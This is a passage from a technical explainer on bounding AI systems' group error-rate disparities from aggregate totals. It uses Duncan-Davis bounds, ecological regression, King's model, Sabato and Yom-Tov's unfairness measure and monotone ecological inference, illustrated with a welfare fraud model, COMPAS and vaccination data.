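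For the three districts, $2(1-\gamma)$ is 0.70, or 70 points. The second limit replaces $1-\gamma$ with the variance of errors within strata divided by the total variance of membership, and it gives 52 points. Both are well above the actual width of 20.8 points, so these limits are useful mainly for planning. To guarantee a range no wider than five points whatever the errors are, an auditor would need a $\gamma$ of at least 0.975. The second limit is much tighter for the faulty update. Days barely separate the groups, so the first limit is close to its maximum of 200 points, but the second is only 19 because the errors were so concentrated on one day.

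The ratio also depends on the size of the units. Merging Districts 1 and 2 cuts it from 0.65 to 0.17.

Researchers who study residential segregation use this ratio under other names. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* lists it as the correlation ratio, or eta-squared, and the PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of research measures, calls it the separation index. An auditor could therefore look up a city's figure before deciding whether neighbourhood totals are worth requesting. The figure would be only a rough guide, because the people subject to an AI system may be distributed differently from the city's residents.

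Thousands of strata don't make up for a low ratio. Elzayn and colleagues studied COVID-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties, using each county's vaccination rate and its Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. The gap in vaccination rates between Republican voters and everyone else could have been anywhere from −77.4 to +52.8 percentage points. Most counties have plenty of both kinds of voter, and the article's estimates imply a ratio of only about 0.11. The range is also wider because vaccination is far more common than a typical AI error.

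### Building homogeneous strata on purpose

Some auditors can choose who is in each stratum. Meta tells advertisers how many times it showed an ad in each media market, a type of US region, but it doesn't report the viewers' race. For *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used voter records that list race to build an audience that was half white people from one set of regions and half Black people from another. Everyone in the audience from a given region was the same race, so Meta's counts by region could serve as counts by race.

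They took the design from *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an earlier audit of Facebook's ad delivery. The design makes the group aggregation ratio 1, which shrinks the range to a single value. But race and region then coincide completely. If Meta showed an ad to more of the white audience, the cause could be race, or it could be that more people in those regions were online or that other advertisers were bidding less there. Imana and colleagues dealt with this by running two ads at once to the same audience and comparing their delivery, since regional conditions affect both ads.

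Someone auditing a welfare model usually can't do this, because they don't decide who claims benefits or where claimants live. The method suits systems where outsiders can choose which people or cases the system acts on.

### What can't even thousands of strata show?

Each stratum has its own two-by-two table, and the totals in every such table are consistent with equal error rates for the two groups. So the auditor can't prove a disparity within any one district where both groups live, however many districts the agency reports. In District 2, for example, group B's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 25% and group A's from 0 to 2.2%, so both could be 2%.

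The agency could therefore respond to the finding of a gap by claiming that its model treats the two groups alike in every district. The totals are consistent with that claim. If both groups had error rates of 15% in District 1, 2% in District 2 and 1.5% in District 3, group B's overall rate would be 11.7% and group A's 1.8%. The 9.9-point gap would arise entirely because three-quarters of group B's decisions were made in District 1, where the error rate is highest.

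The totals don't even rule out lower error rates for group B in every district.

| | Group B's error rate | Group A's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 5.6% | 100% |
| District 2 | 0% | 2.2% |
| District 3 | 0% | 1.5% |
| All | 4.2% | 2.8% |

At the bottom of the range, the gap is +1.3 points. In this case, group A does worse in all three districts but better overall, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. A 100% error rate for group A in District 1 is hard to believe, but ruling it out requires information beyond the totals.

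The gap is real for the people affected, because the model did make errors at a higher rate for group B. But the auditor can't tell from the totals whether the model makes more errors about group B than about other people with similar claims in the same district, or makes more errors about everyone in the district where most of group B lives. The remedy could differ, because in the second case the agency might need to fix something specific to District 1, such as poor local records.

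## Can false positive and false negative rates be bounded?

To bound group B's error rate, an auditor divides by the number of decisions about group B, which the welfare agency published. For the false positive rate, the auditor would divide by the number of honest claims from group B, and for the false negative rate, by the number of fraudulent ones. An agency can publish its total numbers of honest and fraudulent claims without breaking them down by group.

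Suppose 20,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims were fraudulent, four times as many as before. The model wrongly flagged 2,000 of the 80,000 honest claims and missed 1,000 of the fraudulent ones. Group B still made 12,000 of the claims, but nobody has published its base rate, the share of its claims that were fraudulent.

Group B's false positive rate could then be anything from 0 to 100%. It would be 100% if group B made only 2,000 honest claims and the model flagged them all. The false negative rate has the same range, because group B might have made only 1,000 fraudulent claims, all of which the model missed. The two rates can't both be 100%, though. If only 2,000 of group B's claims were honest, the other 10,000 were fraudulent, and the model missed at most 1,000 of those, or 10%.

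Now suppose the auditor learns that 9,600 of group B's claims were honest and 2,400 were fraudulent. The honest claims form one two-by-two table and the fraudulent claims another, and the Duncan-Davis formula applies to each. Group B's false positive rate is at most 2,000 ÷ 9,600, or 20.8%, and its false negative rate is at most 1,000 ÷ 2,400, or 41.7%. Both lower bounds are still zero, and both tables are consistent with equal error rates for the two groups.

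The upper bounds depend on the base rate to very different degrees.

| Group B's base rate | Honest claims | Fraudulent claims | Highest false positive rate | Highest false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11,400 | 600 | 17.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 10,800 | 1,200 | 18.5% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 9,600 | 2,400 | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| 40% | 7,200 | 4,800 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Unknown | ? | ? | 100% | 100% |

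An auditor who knows only that the base rate is between 5% and 20% can conclude that the false positive rate is at most 20.8%. That range puts no limit on the false negative rate, because 600 fraudulent claims are few enough for the model to have missed them all. When the predicted condition is rare, a small error in the base rate causes a large proportional error in the estimated number of people who have it.

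Base rates are also harder to find than group sizes. An auditor can get the size of group B from a census, but not the number of its benefit claims that are fraudulent. The agency may not know that number either, because an agency that investigates only flagged claims never discovers fraud in the others.

### Reports that give decision rates and base rates

Some operators publish each group's decision rate and base rate but not its error rates. In an earlier example, the model flagged 960 of group B's 12,000 claims, and 900 of the 12,000 were fraudulent. The auditor doesn't know how many of the 960 flagged claims were fraudulent.

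Group B had 960 flags but only 900 frauds, so between 60 and 960 of the flags were on honest claims. The group made 11,100 honest claims, so its false positive rate was between 0.5% and 8.6%. Its false negative rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%, because the model could have flagged all the frauds or none of them.

To get the general formula, let $p$ now be a group's decision rate and $b$ its base rate. The share of the group that the model flagged correctly can't be more than $p$ or more than $b$, and by the Fréchet inequalities it is at least $p+b-1$, or zero if that is negative. Subtracting this share from $p$ gives the false positives, and subtracting it from $b$ gives the false negatives. Dividing by the number of people who could have suffered each error, as a share of the group, gives

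$$\max\left(0,\frac{p-b}{1-b}\right) \le \text{false positive rate} \le \min\left(1,\frac{p}{1-b}\right),$$

$$\max\left(0,\frac{b-p}{b}\right) \le \text{false negative rate} \le \min\left(1,\frac{1-p}{b}\right).$$

These are the Duncan-Davis bounds, with honest and fraudulent claims in place of the two demographic groups and flags in place of errors. Unlike the earlier bounds, they can have a lower limit above zero even for a small group, because some flags must be wrong if the model flags more claims than are fraudulent, and some fraud must be missed if it flags fewer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) applies the Fréchet inequalities to a different problem, where the auditor has individual outcomes but only a proxy for group membership.

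As with the women in Chicago, the smaller category has the wider range. Group B had 900 frauds and 11,100 honest claims, so its false negative range is about 12 times as wide as its false positive range.

Both ranges would shrink to exact rates if the operator also published each group's positive predictive value, as the formulas given earlier show.

### Predictions of reoffending in Florida

Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) published the rates needed for this calculation in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The records came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had collected them to study COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. The figures below are for Sabato and Yom-Tov's model, not COMPAS.

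| | Caucasian | African-American |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 37.96% | 54.57% |
| Predicted to reoffend (decision rate) | 28.15% | 51.56% |
| Bounds on false positive rate | 0 to 45.4% | 0 to 100% |
| Bounds on false negative rate | 25.8% to 100% | 5.5% to 88.8% |

The model predicted that 28.15% of Caucasian defendants would reoffend, and 37.96% did. Even if all its predictions of reoffending were right, it missed 25.8% of the Caucasian defendants who reoffended ((37.96 − 28.15) / 37.96). For African-American defendants, the two percentages are much closer, so the model could have missed as few as 5.5% of those who reoffended.

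These ranges are wide, and for each type of error the two groups' ranges overlap. The groups could have equal false negative rates, at any value from 25.8% to 88.8%, or equal false positive rates, but not both.

To see why, start from the fact that every flag is either correct or a false positive:

$$p = b\,(1-\text{false negative rate}) + (1-b)\,(\text{false positive rate}).$$

If both groups had the same two error rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's would give

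$$p_1-p_2 = (b_1-b_2)\,(1-\text{false negative rate}-\text{false positive rate}).$$

If the error rates were equal across groups, the gap in decision rates couldn't be larger than the gap in base rates, because the last bracket can't be more than 1. The gap in decision rates is 23.4 points and the gap in base rates is 16.6, so the model must have had unequal error rates.

The auditor can also conclude that the model wrongly flagged African-American defendants at a higher rate, missed Caucasian reoffenders at a higher rate, or both. If the false positive rates were equal, the false negative rate would have to be at least 20.3 percentage points higher for Caucasian defendants. If the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate would have to be at least 24.4 points higher for African-American defendants.

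Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against an imperfect reference. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that ignoring the straight-line relationship between a test's two performance measures unnecessarily widens the bounds on how common a disease is. In Broward County, an auditor who ignored the relationship would miss the disparity.

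### Checking the bounds against COMPAS itself

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains the full cross-tabulation for the commercial tool, so the bounds can be compared with the actual error rates. Of 3,696 black defendants, COMPAS rated 58.8% as medium or high risk, and 51.4% reoffended. For 2,454 white defendants, the figures were 34.8% and 39.4%.

| | Bounds from the two published rates | True rate |
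|---|---|---|
| Black, false positive | 15.2% to 100% | 44.9% |
| White, false positive | 0 to 57.4% | 23.5% |
| Black, false negative | 0 to 80.1% | 28.0% |
| White, false negative | 11.6% to 100% | 47.7% |

Here too, decision rates differed more between the groups (24 points) than base rates did (12 points), so equal error rates were impossible. Those four percentages would have been enough to prove that the tool's error rates differed by race, but not that both the false positive and false negative rates differed, or that each was roughly twice as high for one group as for the other.

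This check assumes that ProPublica's base rates are correct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its data set had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica calculated from individual records, but it would matter more to an auditor who had to infer those rates from the base rate. For example, if the true base rate for white defendants were 34% and their decision rate stayed at 34.8%, the lower bound on their false negative rate would fall from 11.6% to zero.

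### Equal decision rates can prove unequal error rates

Many auditors have decision rates but no reliable record of who was truly positive. They often check for statistical parity, which means the system flags the same share of each group. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that the anti-discrimination framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses a version of this test for profiling. They compare it with equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

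If two groups have different base rates, a system can have equal decision rates and equal error rates across them only if it flags people who have the condition no more often than people who don't. Such a system is no better than random selection. An auditor who finds equal decision rates and different base rates can therefore conclude that the system, if it is better than random, has different error rates for the two groups.

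Bargh and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that preselects 30% of younger and 30% of older mortgage applicants. Only 10% of the younger applicants would repay on time, compared with a third of the older ones. In each group, the bank fails to select 30% of the applicants who would repay on time, but it wrongly selects 25.6% of the younger applicants who would not and only 10% of the older ones. An auditor who had only the decision and base rates could place the younger group's false positive rate between 22.2% and 33.3%, but the older group's only between 0 and 45%.

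Error rates can differ between groups even when a model scores neither group too harshly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated model in which a given score means the same probability of having a condition in both groups. With one threshold for everyone, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. The rates differ because the condition is more common in group A. Lowering the threshold for group B makes the error rates almost equal, but then the same score can lead to different decisions depending on a person's group.

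An auditor's objection to unequal false positive or false negative rates should depend on the decision the system is used for. A false positive in a detention system keeps someone in custody who would not have reoffended, whereas in a medical screening programme it may lead only to a second test. The bounds can establish that error rates differ between groups, but choosing which rate should be equal across groups requires judging how much harm each error does.

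### A measure of unfairness for many groups

Each group has two error rates, so comparing 50 states or a dozen ethnic groups produces many gaps. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*, proposed a single number that covers all of them, and their 2026 article extends the work. They call this number unfairness, and it is the smallest share of the population that the system must have treated differently from a common baseline.

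The baseline consists of one false positive rate and one false negative rate for everyone. Suppose the baseline for some type of error is $a$ and a group's actual rate is $\alpha$. The system might have given most of the group the baseline treatment and the rest some other treatment. If $\alpha$ is above $a$, the fewest people need different treatment when the system is wrong about every one of them. If $\alpha$ is below $a$, the fewest need it when the system is right about every one of them. The smallest share of the group that the system treated differently is therefore

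$$\eta(a,\alpha)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\alpha}{a} & \text{if } \alpha<a,\\[2mm] 1-\dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-a} & \text{if } \alpha>a,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \alpha=a.\end{cases}$$

Write $w_g$ for group $g$'s share of the population and $\pi_g^y$ for the share of that group whose true label is $y$, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. Then

$$\text{unfairness}=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\ \min_{a^y}\ \sum_g w_g\,\pi_g^y\,\eta(a^y,\alpha_g^y).$$

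The best baseline is always one of the groups' own rates, or 0 or 1, so when the rates are known, a computer only has to try each of these values.

In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the best baseline for defendants who did not reoffend is the white false positive rate of 23.5%. To reach the black rate of 44.9%, the tool must have treated about 502, or 28%, of the black defendants in this category differently. For reoffenders, the best baseline is the black false negative rate of 28.0%, and the tool must have treated about 265 white reoffenders differently. Together these people make up 12.5% of the 6,150 defendants.

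The number is easier to interpret than several gaps, but it doesn't separate people who were harmed from people who benefited. The 265 white reoffenders count towards unfairness because the tool rated them low risk, which presumably benefited them. An auditor who cares about harm to one group would still want the separate rates.

### Finding the least unfairness that fits the totals

An operator's totals may fit both a fair but inaccurate system and an accurate but unfair one. Sabato and Yom-Tov illustrate this with two regions of equal size. In the left region, 30% of people are truly positive and the system flags 50%. In the right region, both figures are 70%.

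| | Error rate | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the totals allow | 10% | 10% |
| As fair as the totals allow | 25% | 0% |

In the first case, the system flags everyone who is truly positive and makes no mistakes in the right region. In the second, it has a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 15% in both regions. If an operator claimed that this system was 90% accurate and had equal error rates, at least one of those claims would be false.

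To combine the two concerns, Sabato and Yom-Tov define the discrepancy as

$$\text{discrepancy}_\beta=\beta\times\text{unfairness}+(1-\beta)\times\text{error rate}.$$

The auditor chooses $\beta$, a weight between 0 and 1. The discrepancy counts only errors when $\beta$ is 0 and only unfairness when it is 1. When $\beta$ is 0.75, treating one person unfairly counts three times as much as making one wrong decision. For each $\beta$, the method finds the smallest discrepancy that fits the published totals, so the true discrepancy can't be lower.

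The auditor knows each group's size, decision rate and base rate. The number of flags in a group is therefore fixed, and each extra flag on someone who is actually negative leaves one fewer for someone who is actually positive. The false positive rate therefore determines the false negative rate, so each group has only one unknown, which must lie within the bounds on the false positive rate derived above. With 50 states as the groups, the two unknown baseline rates bring the total to 52 unknowns.

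Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that a search can skip nearly all combinations of error rates, which are too many to try. Once the baseline is fixed, each group can be handled separately, and its best false positive rate is one of at most four values: the lower bound, the upper bound, the baseline false positive rate, or the value that makes its false negative rate match the baseline. They also prove that the best baseline is either in a short list of pairs or on one of the lines that connect a group's two error rates. The computer checks the list and searches along each line. For rare cancers, this avoids searching a grid of about a trillion points.

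With $\beta$ set to 1, the method gives a lower bound of 3.34% on the unfairness of the logistic regression in Broward County. The model would have this minimum unfairness if it made no false positives and missed 5.5% of African-American reoffenders and 25.8% of Caucasian reoffenders. With 5.5% as the baseline, it must have treated 21.5% of Caucasian reoffenders differently, and Caucasian reoffenders make up 15.6% of all defendants. Sabato and Yom-Tov calculated the true unfairness from the individual records and found that it was 10.44%.

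### How close does the lower bound come?

Sabato and Yom-Tov tested the method on 410 prediction problems made from about 1.1 million records in the 1990 US census. For each problem, they trained a linear model and a decision tree to predict one fact about a person from the others, and grouped people by the state where they worked. They then compared the method's lower bound on unfairness with the true unfairness.

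The median ratio of the lower bound to the true unfairness was 48% for the linear models and 23% for the trees. The method therefore detected about half of the unfairness for a typical linear model and less than a quarter for a typical tree. The 2026 article describes the ratio as true unfairness divided by the bound, but that could never be below 100%, because a lower bound can't exceed the true value. A figure caption in the 2020 paper correctly describes it as the bound divided by the true value.

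An auditor with only the totals can't correct for this by doubling or quadrupling the bound, because the ratio varied widely between problems and the auditor doesn't know the ratio for a particular system. The bound is still useful as a minimum. If it is 5%, the system treated at least 5% of people differently from the baseline.

Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method to a case where nobody had individual outcomes. They built simple classifiers that labelled Bing users as having a particular cancer if they had typed a phrase such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the cancer's name. The classifiers excluded searches such as "do I have" and those mentioning a relative or a pet. The totals were, for each US state, the share of users labelled positive and the official incidence of each cancer.

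The researchers dropped eight of 18 cancer types because the classifiers flagged more than twice or less than half as many people as had the disease. Cancer is rare enough that even a bad classifier treats only a tiny share of the population unfairly, so they divided the results for the other ten by the overall rate of true cases. On that scale, unfairness between states was at least 12% for breast cancer and at least 35% for stomach cancer. If the thyroid classifier's error was no more than 35%, its unfairness was at least 18%. They concluded that lung cancer was the most promising to study further.

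These results show how totals can help researchers decide which classifiers to drop, but the figures assume that Bing users in a state resemble its residents, which is doubtful. The users may be younger or healthier, and any such difference could look like unfairness. Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that if the totals describe a population within some distance of the real one, the resulting unfairness figure is off by no more than that distance. This is reassuring for common outcomes, but for a cancer with a few cases per million people, a mismatch of one person in 100,000 would be larger than the rate of the disease.

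### Why are two groups harder than fifty?

Given a group's decision rate and base rate, its possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates lie on a straight line. A fair system has the same pair of rates for every group, so all the lines must pass through one point. Two lines with different slopes always cross, so with two such groups the auditor can rule out fairness only if the lines cross where a rate would be below 0 or above 100%. With fifty groups, the lines are much less likely to share a point.

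Many fairness audits compare only two groups, such as men and women. Sabato and Yom-Tov tested this case on the Broward County data and on Adult, a widely used data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each data set, they trained an ordinary model and one that gave extra weight to positive cases.

| Prediction and groups | Model | True unfairness | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
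| Income, by sex | Ordinary | 5.10% | 0.52% |
| Income, by sex | Weighted | 7.49% | 2.07% |
| Income, by race | Ordinary | 4.79% | 0.27% |
| Income, by race | Weighted | 6.00% | 0.52% |
| Reoffending, by race | Ordinary | 10.44% | 3.34% |
| Reoffending, by race | Weighted | 10.91% | 3.59% |

The income data have five racial categories, but about 95% of the people are in two of them, so the other three contribute little. On these data, the ordinary model's true unfairness was almost 18 times the bound. The bounds for reoffending were closer to the true values because the gap in decision rates was large compared with the gap in base rates.

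Adding groups helps only if the operator publishes both rates for each one. For example, an auditor could ask for both rates for each combination of race and sex, so two races and two sexes would give four groups and four lines. Predictions with more than two possible answers need a different method. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) provides one, but it gives only a range for the smallest discrepancy.

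The method also gives no useful upper bound on the discrepancy. Sabato and Yom-Tov point out that if the condition is rare enough, even a perfect system's totals are consistent with every flag being on the wrong person. They describe finding a meaningful upper bound as an open problem that may require further assumptions. A regulator could therefore use this method only to fail a system. The Duncan-Davis bounds from a single overall table can be used only to pass one.

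## Which added assumptions narrow the bounds, and do they suit AI systems?

The totals for the welfare agency's three districts show that group B's error rate is between 1.3 and 22.2 percentage points higher than group A's. An auditor can narrow that range without new data only by assuming something about where the errors fell. The strongest assumptions give a single figure, while weaker ones only rule out part of the range.

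### Two ways to get a single figure

Ecological regression, whose conditions Leo Goodman set out in 1953, assumes there are no contextual effects. A contextual effect is a difference in outcomes between members of the same group who are in different strata. For example, poor records in District 1 might raise the error rate for everyone who claims there.

Suppose instead that each group has the same error rate in every district. A district's overall error rate then depends only on its composition, and it follows a straight line as group B's share grows. The line starts at group A's rate, where nobody is in group B, and ends at group B's rate, where everybody is, so its slope is the gap. If district $i$ has $N_i$ decisions, an error rate of $e_i$ and a group B share of $s_i$, and $e$ and $s$ are the overall figures, the slope of the best-fitting line is

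$$\text{regression gap}=\frac{\sum_i N_i(s_i-s)(e_i-e)}{\sum_i N_i(s_i-s)^2}.$$

For the three districts, this gives 15.3 points.

The neighbourhood model, which David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, assumes that place matters and group doesn't. Both groups in a district then have that district's error rate, and a group's overall rate depends on where its members live. With $n_i$ for the number of decisions about group B,

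$$\text{neighbourhood gap}=\frac{\sum_i n_i e_i}{\sum_i n_i}-\frac{\sum_i (N_i-n_i)\,e_i}{\sum_i (N_i-n_i)}.$$

This gives 9.9 points, the same gap as in the agency's possible defence that its model treats the two groups alike in every district.

| | Group B's rate | Group A's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 16.4% | 1.2% | 15.3 points |
| Neighbourhood model | 11.7% | 1.8% | 9.9 points |

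Elzayn and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood gap equals the regression gap multiplied by the group aggregation ratio, which is 0.65 here. They also prove that the two assumptions can't both be true unless the gap is zero or every stratum contains only one group. In the three districts, the gap is at least 1.3 points and both groups live in every district, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

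The neighbourhood estimate always lies within the Duncan-Davis bounds, because equal rates within each district always fit the totals. The regression estimate can fall outside them, as when it put illiteracy among immigrants at −10%. Ansolabehere and Rivers show that any mistake is larger for the smaller group. If group A is 7.3 times the size of group B, a regression estimate that is one point too low for group A is 7.3 points too high for group B.

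Regression can also depend heavily on one unusual place. Without District 1, the line through the other two districts has a slope of only 7.1 points. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* contains a simulation with 20 precincts in which regression estimated one group's rate almost perfectly. Adding one precinct where that group was unusually common and behaved differently moved the true rate from about 51% to 53%, but made the estimate wrong by more than 40 points.

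### King's model

King's 1997 model combines regression with the bounds. It treats each district's pair of group rates as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate is below 0% or above 100%. On a graph with one group's rate on each axis, a district's totals restrict the pair to a line segment. The method estimates the distribution from all the segments together, then uses it to work out which points on each segment are most probable, so its estimates are always consistent with each district's totals.

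King's estimates can still be wrong for the same reason as Goodman's. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) show that both methods implicitly rely on the assumption that group rates are unrelated to composition. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 places each from King's own distribution, but let three background variables influence both the group rates and the composition. Without those variables, King's method had a typical error of 5.1 points, hardly better than the 5.4 points for ordinary regression, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 22% of the time. Including them cut the typical error to 1.6 points, but the intervals still contained the truth only 74% of the time.

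### Cameras, thresholds and staff

Many AI systems are likely to have contextual effects. A police force may have older cameras or worse lighting in some areas. Local managers may set different thresholds for the score above which the system flags someone. Staff at one benefit office may check every flag before acting on it, while staff at another are too busy. Some districts keep better records than others. Any of these differences biases the regression if it is related to group B's share of the district. It often will be, because areas with different populations tend to differ in wealth and public services too.

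Using the same model and threshold in every district doesn't rule out contextual effects. Members of group B in District 1 may be older than those in District 3, or make more complicated claims, and the model may be less accurate on such claims. Group B's error rate would then differ between the two districts.

The neighbourhood model suits errors caused by the site itself, such as those from a broken camera or lost files. It doesn't suit a facial recognition model that is less accurate on darker skin, or a text model that is less accurate on one group's dialect, because such a model makes more errors about that group at every site. An auditor who uses the neighbourhood model assumes that this kind of disparity doesn't exist, though the audit may be meant to test for it.

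### Assuming only a direction

An auditor may not know how large these effects are but still have good reason to think they go in a particular direction. Elzayn and colleagues developed a method for this situation, which they call monotone ecological inference. It relies on two quantities:

- The between-group association, $\delta_B$, compares people in the same district. It is positive if group B's error rate is higher than group A's within districts, on average.
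- The within-group association, $\delta_W$, compares members of the same group in different districts. It is positive if they tend to have higher error rates where group B's share is larger.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that each association determines how far one of the two estimates is from the true gap:

$$\text{true gap}=\text{neighbourhood gap}+\frac{\delta_B}{V},\qquad \text{true gap}=\text{regression gap}-\frac{\delta_W}{\gamma V}.$$

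Here $V$ is the total variance of group membership, 0.1056 in the example, and $\gamma$ is the group aggregation ratio. Both denominators are positive, so the auditor can tell from the sign of each association whether the corresponding estimate is too high or too low.

If group B does worse than its neighbours, the neighbourhood model assigns too few errors to group B, so its estimate of 9.9 points is a minimum. If everyone does worse in districts with more members of group B, regression attributes part of the effect of place to group, so its estimate of 15.3 points is a maximum. The auditor then combines these limits with the Duncan-Davis bounds.

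| Assumption about the three districts | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 to 22.2 points |
| Within districts, group B has the higher error rate | 9.9 to 22.2 |
| Within districts, group B has the lower error rate | 1.3 to 9.9 |
| Members of the same group do worse where more of group B lives | 1.3 to 15.3 |
| Members of the same group do better where more of group B lives | 15.3 to 22.2 |
| The two associations have the same sign | 9.9 to 15.3 |

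Elzayn and colleagues call the assumption in the last row contextual reinforcement. The auditor doesn't have to specify whether the shared sign is positive or negative, because the data show which it is. Under this assumption, the true gap has the same sign as the two estimates and lies between them. In the three districts both estimates are positive, so both associations must be positive.

All these ranges are sharp. They require much weaker assumptions than either single figure, because the auditor never has to claim that an effect is exactly zero. An earlier study of US tax audits, by some of the same researchers, used similar sign conditions on individual records.

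### Vaccination in 3,115 counties

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method using their county data on COVID-19 vaccination. The estimated gap between Republican voters and everyone else was −5.5 points with the neighbourhood model and −47.9 with regression, so a researcher who used only one of them would have reported either a modest difference or a very large one.

They argued that contextual reinforcement was plausible for two reasons. People's health decisions depend partly on those around them, so if Republicans were more reluctant to be vaccinated, Democrats in mostly Republican counties would probably be more reluctant too. Such counties would also be more likely to elect officials who opposed vaccine mandates, which would lower the vaccination rate for everyone.

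| Assumption about vaccination | Gap, Republicans minus others | Narrower than the bounds by |
|---|---|---|
| None | −77.4 to +52.8 points | |
| Republicans have lower rates within counties | −77.4 to −5.5 | 45% |
| Members of the same party have lower rates in more Republican counties | −47.9 to +52.8 | 22% |
| Contextual reinforcement | −47.9 to −5.5 | 67% |

The last range shows that Republicans had the lower vaccination rate, which the bounds alone could not show. The size of the gap is still very uncertain, since one end of the range is almost nine times the other. The two estimates are far apart because the counties' group aggregation ratio is low.

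To check the signs of the two associations, Elzayn and colleagues matched voter registrations to electronic health records for about 1.3 million registered Republicans and Democrats. Both associations were negative. Republicans had lower vaccination rates than Democrats in counties with a similar political make-up, and both parties' rates were lower in counties with a larger Republican share.

The matched records missed many vaccinations. They showed rates of roughly 15% to 32%, whereas the official county rates were mostly between 40% and 80%. A sample can give the right signs even when its levels are wrong, but only if the missing data don't follow the same pattern. For instance, if the health records missed more vaccinations in rural Republican counties, that undercount alone could have produced the downward slope.

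### When the two signs oppose

If the two associations have opposite signs, the true gap is outside the range between the two estimates. Ansolabehere and Rivers give three examples in which the truth is known.

| Gap | Neighbourhood model | Regression | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiteracy, black people minus others, 1930 | +4 | +25 | +14 |
| Illiteracy, foreign-born white people minus others, 1930 | −1 | −15 | +7 |
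| Turnout, black minus white voters, Lee County, 1982 | 0 | −3 | −10 |

Assuming contextual reinforcement would have given a correct range for Black people but not for immigrants. Black people in 1930 were more likely to be illiterate than others in the same state, and states where more of them lived had higher illiteracy. Immigrants were also more likely to be illiterate than others in the same state, but Robinson found that illiteracy was lower where more of them lived. A researcher who assumed reinforcement and used the Duncan-Davis bounds would have wrongly concluded that immigrants' illiteracy rate was 1 to 5 points lower than other people's.

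*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* describes a more extreme case from the 1968 US presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in the counties with the largest black populations. Yet a survey found that only 0.3% of black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for him. White support for Wallace was highest in those counties, which outweighed the near absence of black support.

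An AI operator could create the same pattern by trying to reduce errors. Suppose an agency's model is wrong about 6% of group B's claims and 3% of group A's. The agency knows the model works badly for group B, so it assigns extra staff to the district where most of group B lives, and they catch half of the errors about each group there.

| | Decisions | Group B's share | Group B's rate | Group A's rate | Published error rate |
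|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District with extra staff | 10,000 | 60% | 3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Other district | 10,000 | 10% | 6% | 3% | 3.3% |

Group B's error rate is twice group A's in both districts, but an auditor with only the published totals sees a lower error rate where more of group B lives. Regression estimates the gap, group B's rate minus group A's, at −1.8 points, and the neighbourhood model estimates it at −0.5. If contextual reinforcement held, the gap would lie between those two figures. The true gap is +0.9 points, which is outside that range but within the Duncan-Davis bounds of −4.4 to +8.1 points.

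The reasons for expecting reinforcement in vaccination don't apply to AI errors, because a wrong decision about one claimant doesn't cause wrong decisions about the neighbours. Reinforcement is more plausible if the model uses postcodes and gives higher fraud scores to everyone in areas where many members of group B live, while also making more errors about group B within those areas. It could also happen if the agency spends less on offices in those areas. It is less plausible if the operator sends its best equipment or most careful staff to places with many complaints, or trains a separate model for each site.

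### What evidence could justify a sign?

An auditor could start with laboratory tests to assess the between-group association. If a facial recognition model produces more false matches for one group at the same threshold and image quality, it probably does so within each site as well. But the test has to resemble actual use. If staff at a site check that group's matches more carefully, the group could have the lower error rate by the time the police stop anyone.

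A small set of individual decisions with group labels is more direct evidence. As Elzayn and colleagues point out, it can show the gap's sign even when it is too small or unrepresentative to estimate the gap's size. The auditor should choose those decisions carefully, because a district contributes to $\delta_B$ in proportion to its number of decisions multiplied by both groups' shares, so mixed districts count most. In the example, District 2 has 60% of the weight and District 1 only 24%, even though District 1 has the highest error rate. A finding from District 1 alone therefore wouldn't establish the sign of the average gap.

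An auditor needs evidence about sites to justify a sign for the within-group association. The auditor could ask for each site's camera model, threshold, staffing and proportion of incomplete records, then check whether conditions are worse where group B's share is larger. If all the differences push the error rate in the same direction, a sign is easy to defend. If districts with more members of group B have older cameras but also more human review, the auditor can't determine the sign without knowing which effect is larger.

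The evidence must also be about the same kind of error as the published totals. Evidence about false positives alone doesn't determine the sign for the overall error rate.

### Assuming that contextual effects follow a straight line

Another approach allows contextual effects in either direction but restricts their shape. Suppose each group's error rate changes in a straight line as group B's share of a district grows:

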